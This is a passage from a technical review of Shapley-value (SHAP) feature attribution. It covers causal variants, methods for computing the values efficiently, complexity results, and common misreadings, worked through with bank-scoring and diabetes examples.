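Much of the difference between these methods is in whether they credit an input for the part of its value that it inherited from its causes. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of trains that wait for one another. Suppose train B is 12 minutes late, 10 of them because it waited for train A. The railway should count all 12 minutes to work out what would happen if B ran on time, but only 2 to measure the delay that B added.

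Janzing and colleagues measure what B added by applying Shapley's rule to the SEM's error terms. They argue that both questions are legitimate. Asymmetric Shapley values and DAG-SHAP are closer to the question of what B added. Causal Shapley values mix the two questions, because an input's causes come before it in some orderings and after it in others.

### Learning the causal model

In *On measuring causal contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) use the same kind of value function as Heskes and colleagues, under the name do-Shapley. They apply it both to a model's predictions and to outcomes whose mechanism nobody can inspect. This requires a full causal graph, which may include hidden common causes if the analyst marks which variables they affect. The effect of setting the variables in each coalition must also be identifiable, meaning that the graph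 and the distribution of the observed variables determine it.

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* gives an example in which age affects education, and both affect seniority and salary. The expected salary after setting someone's education to e is

E[salary | do(education = e)] = Σ P(age = a) × E[salary | education = e, age = a], summed over all ages a

The formula uses the ages of the whole workforce, not just those of people with a given level of education, so it doesn't attribute the effect of age to education.

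Other effects are not identifiable. Suppose income affects debt, and wealth, which the bank doesn't record, affects both. The bank then can't tell from its records how much of the correlation between income and debt is due to income's effect on debt and how much to wealth, so it can't work out what would happen to debts, or to scores, if it set people's incomes.

Even when every effect is identifiable, the number of formulas is a practical obstacle. Ten inputs have 1,024 coalitions, and each may need a different formula and its own regression models. The estimand-agnostic approach in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations* replaces these with a single model. The analyst chooses a set of adjustable equations that follow the graph, trains them to reproduce the observed data, and simulates each intervention by replacing the equations of the inputs in the coalition with fixed values. If an effect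 is identifiable, any model with the right graph and the right distribution gives the same answer, even if its equations differ from the real ones.

The researchers tested this on simulated data whose true causal Shapley values they could calculate. They compared four kinds of learned model on 30 data sets of 1,000 cases each. The linear model couldn't reproduce the data and gave poor Shapley values. The three more flexible models did much better, and in general the closer a model came to the true distribution, the more accurate its values were. The results were similar when the researchers hid one of the common causes in a graph where the effects remained identifiable. They also sped up the calculation by skipping redundant coalitions.

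These results show that the method can estimate the values when the graph is known, as it was by design here, but not that it would work with a graph an analyst guessed.

### Effects on average and effects in one case

An intervention in these methods applies to the whole population, so an input can get credit for an effect it didn't have in the case being explained. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) shows this with images of coloured digits. The zeros in the data are pure white, so changing the hue of a zero does nothing. Causal Shapley values still gave hue some credit when a classifier that used colour recognized a zero, because they average over digits that do have a colour.

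Lee and colleagues propose counterfactual Shapley values, which are based on what would have happened in a particular case if some of its inputs had been different. The graph and the data usually don't determine such counterfactuals exactly, so they report a range of possible credits for each input. For the zeros, the range for hue always included 0. Explaining a single case properly therefore takes even more causal knowledge than the other methods require.

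### When the graph is wrong

The bank's credits change across the three graphs, so choosing the right graph matters. Each pair again lists income first and debt second.

| Graph the bank assumes | Asymmetric values | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Income drives debt | +10, 0 | +25, −15 |
| Debt drives income | +30, −20 | +35, −25 |
| Hidden wealth drives both | +20, −10 | +40, −30 |

Every pair of credits sums to 10, so checking the sum can't reveal a wrong graph. The fit to the data may not reveal it either, because with normally distributed inputs, a flexible model trained on the wrong graph would fit as well as one trained on the right graph.

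Reversing the arrow between income and debt moves 20 points of credit under asymmetric values but only 10 under causal Shapley values. With two inputs and a linear prediction function, the causal average includes one sequence that gives the marginal credits, +40 and −30, whichever way the arrow points, so reversing the arrow affects only the other half of the average. This supports Heskes and colleagues' view that causal Shapley values are less sensitive to mistakes in the causal model. But in this example, overlooking a hidden common cause produces a larger error than reversing the arrow. If wealth drives both inputs and the bank assumes that income drives debt, the causal credit to income is 15 points too low.

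If there are no hidden common causes, an analyst who knows the correct causal order can safely draw an arrow from every input to every later one. With enough data, the unnecessary arrows get a strength of zero and leave the causal Shapley values unchanged. Leaving out a real arrow is worse, because the model then can't represent that effect. An analyst who is sure of the order but not of the individual arrows should therefore include too many rather than too few. This advice doesn't apply to asymmetric values, because an extra arrow can remove orderings, as it did in the XOR example.

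*Practical do-Shapley Explanations* states that its method is sensitive to a wrong graph but offers no remedy. The analyst can at least repeat the calculation for each plausible graph. If the bank can't tell whether income affects debt or wealth affects both, it can report that income's causal credit is 25 or 40 points, depending on the graph, and that debt's credit is negative under both.

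## The cost of computing SHAP values

The computation needed for a SHAP value depends on how many coalitions the analyst must evaluate and how much work each value v(S) takes. Evaluating coalitions instead of orderings takes far less work, but each extra input still doubles the number of coalitions.

| Inputs | Orderings | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,576 |
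| 30 | about 2.7 × 10³² | about 1.07 billion |

Each v(S) is itself an average. For marginal SHAP, computing it takes one model run for each background case used to fill in the unknown values. Sankaran (2026), in the course notes *SHAP Computation*, calculates that explaining 100 predictions with ten inputs and 100 background cases takes about 10 million model runs, or roughly three hours at a millisecond per run. With twenty inputs, the same job would take four months.

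### Sampling orderings

The simplest way to save work is to average over a random sample of orderings:

1. Put the inputs in a random order.
2. Starting from the baseline, reveal the applicant's values in that order and calculate v after each one.
3. Credit each input with the change in v when its value is revealed.
4. Repeat this for m orderings and average each input's credits.

An ordering of n inputs passes through n + 1 coalitions. The first is always empty and the last always complete, so those two values need computing only once, and sampling m orderings requires at most m(n − 1) + 2 coalition values. The estimated SHAP values add up to the right total however small the sample.

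The standard error of an input's estimate is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of its credit across orderings and m is the number of orderings sampled. In the earlier example of three correlated inputs, σ for x₁ is about 1.38, so a standard error of 0.05 takes about 760 orderings. Halving that error takes four times as many. Sampling is unnecessary in this example because there are only eight coalitions to evaluate. But the formula doesn't include the total number of possible orderings, so 760 would also be enough for an input with the same σ in a model with a hundred inputs.

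An analyst who doesn't know σ can use a more cautious formula from *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which applies Shapley values to training examples instead of inputs. If v always stays within a range of width r, all n errors are below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

m ≥ (2r²/ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

For a model that outputs a probability, r is 1. To have 95% confidence that every error is below 0.05, the analyst needs about 4,800 orderings for ten inputs and 5,700 for thirty. With ten inputs, sampling takes more work than exact computation, since 4,800 orderings require about 43,000 coalition evaluations and there are only 1,024 coalitions. With thirty inputs, sampling requires about 164,000 evaluations, while exact computation requires about a billion.

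### Pairing each ordering with its reverse

Antithetic sampling uses every sampled ordering twice, once forwards and once backwards. According to *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021), the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1 + c, where c is the correlation between an input's credits in an ordering and in its reverse. An input that comes first in an ordering comes last in its reverse, so a high credit in one often goes with a low credit in the other, and c is negative. For x₁ in the three-input example, c is about −0.77, and the number of orderings needed falls from 760 to about 180.

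*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that a single ordering and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if the value function has no interactions among three or more inputs. The input that comes second in a pair gets their joint effect, and reversing the ordering gives it to the other input. For the function 2x₁ + 4x₂x₃ from earlier, the ordering x₁, x₂, x₃ gives credits of 2, 0 and 4, and its reverse gives 2, 4 and 0. These average to the correct value of 2 for each input. One ordering and its reverse aren't enough in the correlated example, because conditioning on correlated inputs creates a three-way interaction in v even though the prediction function is a plain sum.

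Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a more general reason why pairing works. In the Shapley formula, the value of a coalition and the value of its complement (all the inputs outside it) have equal and opposite weights, so whatever the two values have in common cancels. A random sample that includes one coalition without its complement keeps the common part as noise.

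Pairing helps much less when some inputs nearly determine others. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) reports that pairing often more than doubled the speed of convergence on well-behaved data, but gained little when the covariance matrix was close to singular. Suppose ten inputs are almost copies of one another. Whether an ordering is run forward or in reverse, whichever of them comes first gets nearly all the credit and the other nine get almost nothing, so pairing reduces the number of orderings needed by only a ninth.

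### Kernel SHAP as a regression

When an analyst samples orderings, each coalition value contributes to the credits of at most two inputs: the last one revealed and the next one. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets more out of each value by treating the problem as a regression. It looks for one number per input such that, for every coalition S, the baseline plus the numbers of the inputs in S is as close as possible to v(S). The numbers must add up to the prediction minus the baseline, and each squared error has the weight

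w(S) = 1 / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988 that the solution of this regression is the Shapley value.

For the bank's income and debt, v is 10 points above the baseline when only income is known and 20 below it when only debt is known. The two weights are equal, so the regression minimizes

(φ₁ − 10)² + (φ₂ + 20)², subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 10

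The solution is φ₁ = 20 and φ₂ = −10, the conditional SHAP values found earlier.

The full regression has a term for every coalition, so it doesn't reduce the computation by itself. Kernel SHAP reduces it by fitting the regression to a random sample of coalitions, drawn with probabilities proportional to their weights. With ten inputs, any particular coalition of one input is 70 times as likely to be drawn as any particular coalition of five.

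In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) instead sample coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores. A leverage score measures how much one data point can affect a regression. They prove that a coalition S has a score of 1/C(n, |S|) in this regression. Their method, Leverage SHAP, can therefore pick a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. With ten inputs, coalitions of one or nine inputs make up 39% of Kernel SHAP's draws and 22% of Leverage SHAP's.

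Musco and Witter prove that on the order of n log n coalition values are enough for a fit almost as good as the full regression. The error in the estimated SHAP values also depends on how well a sum of separate effects can approximate v, so strong interactions make the estimates worse. On eight data sets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimized Kernel SHAP in the standard software. Pairing coalitions with their complements, which both methods do, had a larger effect and cut the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more.

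When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, nobody had proved a comparable guarantee for Kernel SHAP. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* now shows that on the order of n log⁴n coalition values are enough for Kernel SHAP, and n log²n for Leverage SHAP. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that Kernel SHAP needs more values than Leverage SHAP.

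Another way to improve the regression is to add interactions. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, fit a coefficient for each chosen group of inputs and split it equally among the group's members, as in Harsanyi's dividends. They also prove that Kernel SHAP with paired coalitions gives exactly the same estimates as a regression that includes every pairwise interaction, so pairing provides the benefit of those terms without fitting them.

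Including larger interactions takes more computation, because the regression needs more coalition values than it has coefficients. A hundred inputs have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. OddSHAP, proposed in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, uses a preliminary model to pick out the interactions that matter. It was the most accurate method in the paper's tests that used many coalition values.

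### Correcting a simpler model

In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) combine regression with sampling. They fit a simpler function g to the sampled coalition values and calculate the Shapley values of g exactly. They then estimate the Shapley values of the difference v − g from the sample and add the two results, which additivity allows. The sampling noise depends only on how far g is from v. To keep the estimates unbiased, they fit g on nine-tenths of the sample and estimate the correction on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth.

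The function g can be any model whose Shapley values are easy to calculate. The most accurate version, Tree MSR, uses decision trees. The table shows the average errors on eight data sets with 40 coalition values per input. Each error is the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and true values, divided by the sum of the squared true values.

| Method | Relative squared error | Multiple of Tree MSR's error |
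|---|---|---|
| Sampling orderings | 0.00148 | 11 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | 6.5 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 3.4 |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1 |

The squared error from sampling orderings is inversely proportional to the sample size, so matching Tree MSR's accuracy would take about 11 times as many coalition values. But the unsquared errors are only about 4% for sampled orderings and 1% for Tree MSR. Any of the four methods would be accurate enough for many purposes.

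Tree MSR did worse than Kernel SHAP when there were few coalition values to learn from. The test also favoured Tree MSR somewhat, because the models explained on the larger data sets were random forests, which trees should imitate well. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on neural networks and found that Tree MSR's accuracy varied widely between data sets, while Leverage SHAP did better than Kernel SHAP. Leverage SHAP therefore looks like the safer choice for a neural network.

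An analyst with thousands of predictions to explain can also train a second model to predict the SHAP values. Sankaran describes training it on rough estimates for many cases, so that the errors partly average out. The trained model can then estimate SHAP values for a new case without evaluating any coalitions. But training can take a lot of computation, and if the rough estimates are too noisy, the second model will learn the wrong values.

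### Averaging the regressions once

For a linear model, marginal SHAP takes only one multiplication per input. Conditional SHAP takes much more work, but Chen and colleagues found a way to do most of it in advance. They assume that the inputs are normally distributed, so the regressions in each ordering are the same for every applicant and only the applicant's values change.

For the bank, income gets 0.5 times its distance from the average if it comes first. If debt comes first, income gets 2 times its residual, which is its own distance minus half of debt's. Averaging these, and doing the same for debt, gives

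credit to income = 1.25 × (income − 50) − 0.5 × (debt − 20)
credit to debt = 0.75 × (income − 50) − 2.5 × (debt − 20)

An applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 30 gets 25 − 5 = 20 for income and 15 − 25 = −10 for debt, as before. The bank can use the same four numbers for every other applicant. They form a matrix that contains the average over both of its structural equation models, so the bank has to average the models only once.

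Computing the exact matrix for n inputs takes on the order of n³2ⁿ steps, because each of the 2ⁿ coalitions requires inverting a matrix, which takes up to about n³ steps. That is around 8 billion steps for twenty inputs, which an ordinary computer can manage, but about 7 × 10¹⁶ for forty. With that many inputs, the analyst can instead estimate the matrix from a sample of orderings, which still takes much less computation than drawing a new sample for every applicant.

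### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs, and each path through the tests ends at a leaf with a prediction. A leaf's contribution to v depends only on the inputs tested along its path. TreeSHAP uses this to calculate exact Shapley values without listing the coalitions. For each path, it keeps running totals that cover all coalitions at once.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the running time as O(TLD²) for T trees with L leaves each and a depth of D, so the number of steps grows no faster than T × L × D². A hundred trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6 need roughly 230,000 steps per prediction, regardless of the number of inputs.

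TreeSHAP offers two value functions. The marginal version uses background cases. The path-dependent version follows both branches when the tree splits on an unknown input, and weights each branch by the share of training cases that took it. This only approximates the conditional average, and the result can depend on how the tree is arranged.

In the earlier travel survey, Dev is 40, and a tree can reproduce all four people's predicted trips by splitting first on either licence or age. The true conditional average given only Dev's age is 8 trips. The path-dependent method gives 8 for the tree that splits on age first. For the tree that splits on licence first, it gives 6, the same as the marginal average, because it puts a quarter of the weight on the leaf for licence holders, which predicts 12 trips, and the rest on the leaf for 40-year-olds without a licence, which predicts 4.

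The marginal version can be slow because the basic method compares every case with every background case. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes an algorithm that processes the two sets separately, so its running time depends on the sum of their sizes instead of the product. The running time also includes a term that grows as 3 to the power of the tree depth. This term is 729 for the trees of depth 6 in the paper's experiments, but about 43 million for a depth of 16.

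Linear TreeSHAP reduces the computation for one tree from LD² to LD, as *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) explains. But an algorithm that is exact in theory can still fail because of rounding errors. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) tests for this by checking whether the credits add up. For trees of depth 100, the totals from the standard SHAP software were wrong by about 10⁹, and those from Linear TreeSHAP by at least 10¹⁸⁶. QuadraSHAP's totals were correct to about 13 decimal places. It was also 2 to 4 times faster than Linear TreeSHAP and 15 to 30 times faster than the standard software. Trees this deep are unusual, but checking the sum is worth doing because it takes almost no computation.

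Another recent method avoids the running totals by writing the Shapley value as an integral. Suppose each of the other inputs is known with probability q, independently of the rest. The Shapley value is the expected marginal contribution, averaged over all q from 0 to 1. For one leaf, this expected contribution is a polynomial in q, so it can be integrated exactly using a few well-chosen values of q. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) uses eight values, which is exact for routes with up to 16 different inputs and very accurate beyond that. It was typically 2.3 times faster than a similar method that uses more values of q for deeper trees.

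### Estimating the conditional distributions

Marginal SHAP can use the same background cases for every coalition, but conditional SHAP needs a different distribution for each one. With ten inputs, 1,022 coalitions are neither empty nor complete, so the analyst needs 1,022 conditional distributions, each evaluated at the applicant's values.

If the inputs are normally distributed, one covariance matrix determines all of these distributions. Otherwise, the analyst has to choose how to estimate them. Chen and colleagues list several methods from earlier work: weighting the rows of data by similarity, assuming a particular family of distributions, or training a neural network to fill in whichever inputs are missing.

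Sampling more orderings doesn't correct errors in these estimates. In the bank example, the applicant's conditional credit for income is 40 − 40ρ, where ρ is the correlation between income and debt. If the true value of ρ is 0.5 and the bank estimates it from 100 normally distributed records, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.075. The credit then has a standard error of about 3 points, even though the bank can average over both orderings exactly. Reducing this to 0.3 points would take about 10,000 records.

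*Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) proves a general limit on this kind of error for asymmetric Shapley values. If every estimate of v is within some distance of the truth, the credits are off by at most twice that distance, plus the error from sampling orderings. The factor of two arises because each credit is a difference between two values of v. The same argument works for an average over all orderings.

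### When exact values are out of reach

TreeSHAP runs in polynomial time, meaning the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Computer scientists have studied when such an algorithm exists. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class of counting problems. A polynomial-time algorithm for a #P-hard problem would imply that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

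*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), by Van den Broeck and colleagues, gives the main results. According to a summary by Companeetz and colleagues, calculating SHAP values for independent inputs is exactly as hard as calculating the model's average prediction. Both are easy for decision trees and for some restricted kinds of logical circuit, but intractable for neural networks.

Correlated inputs can make SHAP values hard to compute even for the simplest models. In a naive Bayes distribution, one variable directly affects all the others, as a disease affects its symptoms, and the others are otherwise unrelated. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing conditional SHAP values is #P-hard for this distribution even if the model depends on only one input. Each known symptom changes the probability of the disease by its own factor, so every coalition can give a different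 expected prediction, and there is no obvious way to group the coalitions. Marginal SHAP values, by contrast, are trivial to compute for a model that returns one input.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends the easy cases for marginal SHAP to data from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and influences each input in turn. The table shows what is known about exact calculation in these cases.

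| SHAP values | Distribution of the inputs | Model | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal or conditional (identical here) | Independent | Decision trees, some restricted circuits | Polynomial |
| Marginal or conditional (identical here) | Independent | Neural networks in general | #P-hard |
| Marginal | Hidden Markov model | Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that predict quantities | Polynomial |
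| Conditional | Naive Bayes | Even models that depend on one input | #P-hard |

These results are about the worst case, so a particular neural network's SHAP values may still be easy to compute. They also concern exact values. Sampling can achieve a given absolute error with a reasonable amount of computation, but guaranteeing a given percentage error is NP-hard, as Musco and Witter note, because a very small SHAP value is hard to tell apart from zero.

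### Provable bounds for neural networks

A sampling method estimates SHAP values with a margin of error that holds only with some probability. VeriSHAP, the algorithm in *Verified SHAP*, gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the marginal SHAP values of a neural network. It starts with all the coalitions in one group and bounds the network's output over the whole group. It then splits the group by whether a chosen input is known, calculates tighter bounds for each part, and keeps splitting.

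The weight of each group is the probability that a random ordering puts the group's known inputs before the one being credited and its excluded inputs after it. VeriSHAP computes this probability with a simple formula, without listing the coalitions. If the network is linear across a whole group, the upper and lower limits are equal and the group doesn't need to be split further.

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with software that evaluates every coalition. Full enumeration was faster for up to 2²⁰ coalitions, taking 4 seconds on one data set where VeriSHAP took 18. Beyond that, it ran out of memory. VeriSHAP found exact values for a problem with 2²⁵ coalitions in just over five minutes. On a problem with 2⁶⁰ coalitions, VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to find each value to within 10% of the network's output, but couldn't reach 1% within the ten-minute limit.

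The running time depends heavily on the network and the data. VeriSHAP took only 34 seconds to find exact values for an image divided into 64 squares, which has 2⁶⁴ coalitions, because the network's output was the same for many of them. But it couldn't find useful bounds on three data sets with fewer than 60 inputs. For now, it may be most useful for checking how accurate the sampling methods are on neural networks, which researchers could previously do only for small problems.

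### Savings from a causal graph

Knowing the causes can reduce the computation as well as change the answer. Causal Shapley values are based on setting inputs, and setting an input makes no difference if every path from it to the outcome passes through inputs that are already set. In a chain of ten inputs where each affects only the next and the last affects the outcome, only the coalition's input closest to the outcome matters. Computing ten values and the baseline therefore covers all 1,024 coalitions.

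*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that groups coalitions that must have the same value. Each group has a smallest member, called an irreducible set, from which no input can be removed without unblocking a path. The algorithm finds all the groups without listing every coalition, evaluates each group once, and gives the exact do-Shapley values in O(r(n + e + t)) time, where r is the number of irreducible sets, e is the number of arrows in the graph, and t is the time needed to evaluate one coalition.

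The number of irreducible sets, r, ranges from about n to 2ⁿ. In graphs learned from 156 real data sets, it was often far below 2ⁿ. When there are too many groups to evaluate, the method samples them without evaluating any group twice. As the number of evaluations approached r, its error was up to several orders of magnitude lower than that of the best general methods.

This saving disappears when the outcome is the output of a model that uses every input directly. No input can then block another, so all 2ⁿ coalitions are irreducible. The bank's score uses both income and debt, so the bank has to evaluate all four coalitions. If the score used only debt, setting both income and debt would give the same value as setting debt alone, so three values would be enough. The method is therefore more useful for explaining real-world outcomes, or models that use only a few of the variables in the graph.

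Witter and colleagues also made it easier to check whether the data and the graph determine the causal Shapley values. If the data and the graph determine the effect of setting each input on its own, they also determine the effect of setting every coalition. An analyst with ten inputs can therefore check ten effects before starting, rather than risk finding a problem halfway through a long calculation.

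Asymmetric Shapley values can be easy to calculate where conditional SHAP is #P-hard. In a naive Bayes distribution, the variable that affects all the others comes first in every permitted ordering. Its credit is v with only that variable known, minus the baseline. Once its value is known, the remaining inputs are independent, so their credits are ordinary SHAP values for independent inputs. Companeetz and colleagues use this to prove that the asymmetric values take polynomial time for a class of models if and only if ordinary SHAP does when the inputs are independent. The asymmetric values therefore take polynomial time for decision trees, provided that the arrows in the naive Bayes distribution are also the true causal arrows.

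For other graphs, Companeetz and colleagues group the orderings that put the same inputs before the one being credited. A standard test network called Child, which they simplified slightly, has 741 billion permitted orderings but only about 2,000 groups per input. Their program found all the groups in less than a second. The method for finding the groups requires a graph shaped like a tree, with at most one direct cause per input, and works best when the chains of causes are short.

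In a more complicated graph, the analyst can sample the permitted orderings, but drawing them with equal probability takes some care. Suppose income drives debt and age is unrelated to both. Age comes first in only one of the three permitted orderings, but an analyst who picks the first input by tossing a coin between income and age will put age first half the time. The correct method is to choose each starting input with probability proportional to the number of permitted orderings that begin with it. Counting these orderings is intractable for some graphs, though approximate methods exist. On the Child network, 1,000 sampled orderings took about a second to draw and gave an average relative error of around 8%, with the largest percentage errors on the smallest values.

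## What a SHAP value says about the model and about the world

People can draw wrong conclusions even from exactly calculated SHAP values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists some from published research, such as the claim that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's SHAP value, or that an input with a larger SHAP value matters more to the phenomenon being predicted. An analyst can check a claim about the model by running the model, but a claim about the phenomenon needs other evidence, because a model can predict an outcome well from inputs that don't cause it.

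### Changing an input

In the first bank example, the applicant scored 595, the average score was 580, and marginal SHAP attributed +40 points to income. Those 40 points come from the whole difference between the applicant's income and the average income. Raising this applicant's income by one unit adds 2 points.

When inputs interact, even moving an input over that whole distance can change the output by an amount other than its SHAP value. Kumar and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the SHAP value is an average of marginal contributions, and the effect of changing that input alone is only one of them.

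The sign of a SHAP value also doesn't show whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output. An applicant with an income of 30, which is 20 below average, gets a SHAP value of −40 for income, but a higher income would raise their score. For a linear model, dividing the marginal SHAP value by the input's difference from its average gives the coefficient (here −40 / −20 = 2), whose sign shows the direction.

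When a function is curved, an input's SHAP value may not show which way to change the input to raise the prediction. Kumar and colleagues use the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 0 and the prediction at x = 1 is 2, so x gets a credit of +2. But 2 is the function's maximum, so changing x in either direction lowers the prediction.

If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average 0, every input gets an equal share of the prediction. Suppose the inputs are 10, 1 and 0.1. The prediction is 1, and each input gets 1/3. Adding 0.1 to the smallest input doubles the prediction, while adding 0.1 to the largest raises it by only 1%. The equal shares therefore don't indicate which input is worth changing.

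Suppose the bank lends only to people who score at least 600, and the applicant is 5 points short. The credits of +40, −30 and +5 explain why the applicant scored 15 points above average, but the applicant may want to know how to get 5 more. Under the formula, 2.5 more units of income or about 1.7 fewer units of debt would be enough. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of some particular alternative. That alternative is often not the average prediction.

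### When an input gets no credit

A SHAP value near zero doesn't prove that an input is unimportant, though it is easily mistaken for proof. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patient survival.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a small counterexample. Setting the free parameter in their example to 1 gives this model:

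| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows are equally likely, and both inputs equal 1 in the case being explained. The expected prediction is 0 if neither input is known (the baseline), 1 if only x₁ is known, 2 if only x₂ is known, and 1 if both are known. The credit to x₁ is therefore +1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, which averages to 0. The credit to x₂ is +2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which averages to 1.

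So x₂ gets all the credit, although changing x₂ here would leave the prediction at 1. Changing x₁, which gets no credit, would raise the prediction to 3.

Researchers in formal explainability call an input relevant if it is in a minimal set of inputs whose values are enough to fix the prediction. In this example, x₁ = 1 fixes the prediction by itself, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant input can get zero credit while an irrelevant one gets some, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs. Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to models that predict quantities, including very smooth models.

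These results show that SHAP values don't test relevance in this sense, but they don't show that the credits are wrong as averages of changes in the expected prediction. The model uses x₂, which moves the prediction from −5 to 3 when x₁ is 0, and SHAP values take account of such inputs because they compare the prediction being explained with the average prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common these functions are. Reporting the two credits of +1 and −1 for x₁ beside their mean would prevent the mistake in this example.

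### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is much more general. They consider someone who sees only an input's credit and has to decide between two claims about the model near the case in question, for instance that the prediction rises with the input or that it falls. The person can use any rule to decide. Its sensitivity and specificity are the chances of a correct answer when each of the two claims is true, taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

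specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule based on the credit can guarantee anything better.

The theorem has three main premises:

- The credits add up to the prediction minus the baseline, and if the model is a sum of separate terms, each input's credit depends only on its own term.
- Some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood that the person is asking about.
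- The model could have any of the behaviours in question near the case, and could be made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

A model with one input is enough to show why the theorem holds. The input's SHAP value is the prediction at x minus the average prediction. Changing the model's curve far from x changes the average, and so the SHAP value, without changing the slope at x. A curve that rises at x can therefore have the same SHAP value there as one that falls.

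Marginal SHAP satisfies the premise about separate terms, but conditional SHAP does not when inputs are correlated, because part of one input's credit then comes from another input's term. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that case. Conditional SHAP still has the same weakness, because the two methods are identical for a model with one input.

The least favourable model may be one that nobody would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider average performance. Take the curves f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, and suppose the background values of x average 0 and their squares average 0.6. Raising x raises the prediction if a is above 0.5, but the SHAP value is positive only if a is above 2.5. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, the SHAP value has the wrong sign about 30% of the time.

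They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and tried SHAP and other methods on two tasks: predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and detecting whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the output at the point in question, sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did well on images.

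The test of direction was harder on SHAP than necessary, because it treated a high SHAP value as a sign that raising the input would help. This rule fails even for a linear model whenever an input is below its average, as with the applicant whose income is 30. If inputs are below average about half the time, the rule is no better than a coin toss. It would have been fairer to divide the SHAP value by the input minus its average. This doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every rule.

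The theorem does not depend on the model being highly non-linear, since the proof needs only a few straight pieces outside the neighbourhood. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) therefore understates the result when it says the theorem is unsurprising because nobody should expect a simple sum to capture a highly non-linear model. Its suggestion to give credit to groups of inputs is more useful, because a group can get credit for a joint effect that no single input has.

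The theorem doesn't apply to a model known to be linear, and it doesn't affect how SHAP values account for the difference between a prediction and the average. Where it does apply, a practical remedy is to run the model again with different inputs. The bank needs one run to find out what 5 more units of income would do to a score. Searching for any sensitivity at all takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detecting it.

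### When the outcome causes the input

A model calculates its prediction from the inputs, so the inputs always cause the prediction. But the real outcome may cause some of the inputs, as when diabetes raises blood glucose. A doctor who sees a large SHAP value for glucose can conclude that the model relies on it, but not that lowering a glucose reading would prevent diabetes.

In the example of breakfast and diabetes, Martin and Haufe generate the glucose reading G from the carbohydrates eaten, C, and the presence of diabetes, Y:

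G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U

Y is 1 for 15% of patients and 0 for the rest. C is normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise U is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. (In the paper's notation, 25 and 10 are variances, but its derivation uses 10 as a standard deviation.) Y, C and U are independent.

If both inputs are known, the probability of diabetes is σ(0.4 × (G − 0.4 × C − 109.3)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Consider a patient with a glucose reading of 140 who has eaten 85 units of carbohydrate:

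| What the doctor knows | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Carbohydrates | 15% |
| Glucose | 61% |
| Both | 21% |

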